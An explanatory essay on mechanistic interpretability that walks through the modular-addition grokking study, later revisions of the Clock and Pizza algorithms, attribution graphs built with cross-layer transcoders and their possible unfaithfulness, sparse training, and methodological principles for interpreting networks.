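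### What access does not provide

Jonas and Kording could read every wire of their chip but still did not find out how it computes. Language models are far larger. Someone reading one weight a second would need more than 3,000 years to read a model with 100 billion weights. A computer can read them quickly, but researchers have to decide what it should look for. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main obstacle to a theory of these networks is their complexity, since nothing about them is hidden.

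Features spread over many units make the search harder. Suppose that f measures how French a text is, g measures how formal it is, and two units compute

unit 1 = 0.6f + 0.8g

unit 2 = 0.8f − 0.6g

Both units respond to both properties. Adding 0.6 × unit 1 to 0.8 × unit 2 gives exactly f, but the researcher has to know which sum to try. Any other pair of directions at right angles would describe the two activations just as completely.

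A network may also have no short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say the field depends on a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism. The weak form holds that people can understand most of what matters to the behaviour of neural networks, and the strong form that they can understand all of it. If the conjecture is false, models may rely on "alien concepts" that nobody could grasp, however well they were explained. The paper leaves the argument for the conjecture to future work.

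Finally, researchers have little theory about what a language model computes, whereas the fly researchers started with an equation. Simon and colleagues think a theory of deep learning is emerging, but it mostly describes training and broad statistics of the trained network. Such a theory could explain why networks tend to learn certain things without explaining any particular circuit. Simon and colleagues compare the theory to physics and interpretability to biology.

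### Which problems disappear

| Problem in studying brains | With full access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Removed | The computer can record every unit |
| Noise | Removed | The same input produces the same activations |
| Unknown connection strengths | Removed | Every weight is a stored number |
| Imprecise intervention | Reduced | Researchers can change one unit exactly, but may still create an unnatural state |
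| Compensation | Reduced | Later layers can still respond to the damage, but researchers can hold them fixed |
| Narrow inputs | Reduced | Researchers can choose any input, but cannot try them all |
| Degeneracy | Reduced | Researchers know exactly which network they have, but another may solve the task differently |
| False positives | Reduced | Fresh inputs and randomized copies are cheap, but there are more candidates to test |
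| Choice of description | Unchanged | Units, directions and larger groups can all describe the same weights |

If this is right, researchers with full access should be able to agree on what happens when they change a network, but still disagree about how to describe it. The history of one very small network fits this prediction well.

### Reading addition from the weights

For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The network had four attention heads, 512 ordinary units and about 226,000 weights. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest until after about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it got almost all of them right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

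The team started with the embedding of the numbers. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably strong, and the later layers used only five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A frequency k places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding supplies the sine and cosine of this angle. The network then has to add the two numbers' angles, as in the Clock algorithm:

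cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

score = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others, but with only one frequency the margin can be tiny. An answer that is 8 too high almost ties at frequency 14, and the other frequencies rule it out:

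| Frequency | Score of the right answer | Score of an answer 8 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Total, if all count equally | 5 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues could work out the network's last step from its weights without running it. They multiplied together the two sets of weights that lead from the 512 units to the 113 answers. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, reproduced the product with an error of less than 0.55%.

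They also needed the activations for the middle step. Along those ten directions, the units' combined activity matched the sine or cosine of w(a + b), which explained 93–98% of the variance. For 433 of the 512 units, a simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

They then tested the explanation by changing the network. Replacing the activations of all 433 units with their formulas raised the loss, the error that training reduces, by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made performance much worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. Few explanations of a brain circuit have passed tests this strict. But the task was exactly defined and involved well-understood mathematics, which is rarely true of the tasks a language model performs.

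### The step that researchers revised

Later researchers kept the formula for the scores but changed the account of the middle step. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who disputed the Clock algorithm, describe the input to each first-layer unit as

cos(wa + p) + cos(wb + q)

where p and q are offsets that differ from unit to unit. Such a unit adds two waves and sets negative totals to zero, but it never multiplies the waves, as the formula for cos(w(a + b)) requires.

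A group of these units can do the multiplication together. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves this for units with random offsets, each of which contributes to answer c with the weight cos(wc + p + q). As the number of units grows, the probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1. Averaged over the offsets, a unit adds about

0.14 × cos(w(a + b − c))

to the score of answer c. This is Nanda and colleagues' formula on a smaller scale, although no unit computes it alone.

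In most of the architectures that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested, the two offsets of a unit were nearly equal. The average is then about

0.21 × |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor falls to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, which is the weakness of the Pizza algorithm. In networks that kept a and b in separate parts of the input, the offsets were unrelated and this weakness largely disappeared. The two apparent algorithms may therefore be one method with different offsets.

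A good fit alone would not have settled this. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial outputs for the Clock and Pizza algorithms and found that the terms of either one explained 81% of the variance in the other's outputs. Someone who tried only one could easily have accepted the wrong algorithm. Adding the Pizza terms to the Clock terms was a better test. It raised the explained variance by 19 percentage points for artificial Pizza outputs, but by at most 0.12 points for the trained networks in the study, about as much as for noise. Those networks' outputs therefore followed the Clock formula, though this does not show how their first layers worked.

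*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) questions even the shape of the waves. In 256-unit networks that add modulo 97, the input weights looked more like square waves, which jump between two values, than smooth ones. To find out why, the team built networks by hand and found that square waves gave more accurate answers when units set negative totals to zero, while smooth waves did when units squared their totals. The team suggests that earlier studies found smooth waves because the units in their networks squared their totals.

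### Attribution graphs

Nobody has found a comparable set of formulas for a whole language model. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed tracing a model's computation on one prompt at a time. Their method first replaces part of the model with a substitute that is easier to interpret.

A transformer alternates between attention heads and blocks of ordinary units. The substitute replaces the blocks of units with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can also contribute directly to the outputs of later layers.

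For a given prompt, researchers hold the attention patterns and the rescaling at their original values. The features then affect one another linearly, so researchers can divide the input to each feature exactly among the earlier features that contributed to it. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the model's next word.

The features don't reproduce the blocks perfectly. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes two kinds of substitute. A full substitute uses only the features, while a local one, built for a single prompt, also adds back whatever the features missed. Suppose the original model scores the right word 10 and a rival word 8. If the features account for only 7 of the 10 but all of the 8, the full substitute picks the rival. The local substitute adds the missing 3 as an error term and picks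 the right word.

A local substitute always agrees with the original model on its prompt, so this agreement is not evidence that the graph is correct. The graph also shows that the error term contributed 3, but not what produced it.

The full substitute is a better test of the features. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the Anthropic work, reports that the largest substitute's top choice for the next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. This figure doesn't measure how many prompts researchers can explain, because the substitute may reach the same token by a different route, and a graph may still be informative when the full substitute chooses a different token.

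*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a small network of logical rules whose steps the researchers knew. They found that a transcoder can take a different route from the network, replacing a chain of steps with a set of shortcuts. Suppose that x activates h in one layer, and h activates y in the next. A transcoder could represent this with one feature for h and another for y. But a single feature that responds to x could also write both h and y directly, and training favours this version because it penalizes active features. The graph would then show x leading straight to y. Someone who relied on it would expect y to stay active if h were removed, but in the real network y would turn off.

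The evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary and comes from cases in which single-layer and cross-layer transcoders implied very different circuits for the same behaviour. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have reproduced and extended the tracing method. However, the graphs it produces could all contain the same shortcuts if they are made with the same kind of transcoder.

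### Networks with fewer weights

Another approach is to train networks to be easier to interpret from the start. Barez and colleagues include weight-sparse training, which forces most weights to zero, among the methods for doing this.

The benefit of removing connections grows quickly with the number of layers. If every unit has 1,000 incoming connections, a billion paths lead into it from three layers back. Keeping 1% of the connections leaves each unit with ten inputs and 1,000 such paths, few enough to check by hand.

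Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that fewer paths do not guarantee that circuits will be easier to tell apart. A sparse network is also trained separately from the chatbots people already use, so even a perfect explanation of it might not apply to them.

### Studying a known formula as a naturalist would

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability "the strange science". Physicists look for a formula that describes what they observe, whereas interpretability researchers already have the formula, since a network is a very long one, and run experiments to find out what it does. They are like biologists who know every reaction in every cell but can't explain how the body works.

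Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that researchers can't interpret data without making assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that their effects add up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to match a network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, a standard the shortcuts above would fail.

Hu and colleagues offer a procedure for getting from experiments to such explanations. They start from the point that every conclusion depends on how researchers measured the network, and add five principles. The addition network illustrates each of them:

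| Principle | Question about the addition network |
|---|---|
| Treat the choice of what to explain as a hypothesis | Should researchers explain single units, or groups that share a frequency? |
| Distinguish information that is present from information the network uses | The embedding contains six frequencies, but which do later layers use? |
| Distinguish whether a part matters from what it does | Removing a frequency does harm, but what does the frequency contribute? |
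| Distinguish what the parts do from how they work together | How can units that only add waves produce a product? |
| Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the first choice | Which of the answers also hold for other networks? |

Hu and colleagues intend researchers to go through these questions more than once. In the addition network, for example, work on the later questions changed the answer to the first. Researchers began by fitting formulas to single units, but had to study groups of units to see where the product came from.

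The five principles help researchers choose between explanations, but researchers still have to think of the explanations themselves. Someone who never thought of placing numbers on a circle could follow all five and still not discover how the network adds.

### Checkpoints, retraining and planted mechanisms

Researchers can also save copies of a network, called checkpoints, throughout its training and go back to any of them. Nanda and colleagues used checkpoints to find out when the addition circuit formed. At each one, they removed the five key frequencies from the output and measured how much worse the network did on its training sums. They also kept only those frequencies and measured how well the network did.

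During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised sums without using the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them increasingly but still failed on new sums. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, it lost the memorised answers, and its performance on new sums suddenly improved. The circuit had therefore formed well before it was noticeable in the network's behaviour. But Nanda and colleagues had to know which frequencies the finished network used before they could look for them in earlier versions, and they had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

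Retraining lets researchers test what causes such changes. Nanda and colleagues suspected that the network dropped the memorised answers because training penalised large weights. When they trained networks without this penalty or anything similar, the networks never grokked. A neuroscientist can raise another animal, but cannot start the same brain again with one thing changed. Retraining can also show whether a result is typical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used it this way when they compared the offsets in hundreds of networks.

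Researchers can also plant a mechanism in a network and see whether a method finds it. In the test of cross-layer transcoders, knowing the mechanism let researchers find an error that the network's outputs could not reveal. But people can plant only mechanisms they already have in mind, a drawback Lindsay also saw in handmade test data.
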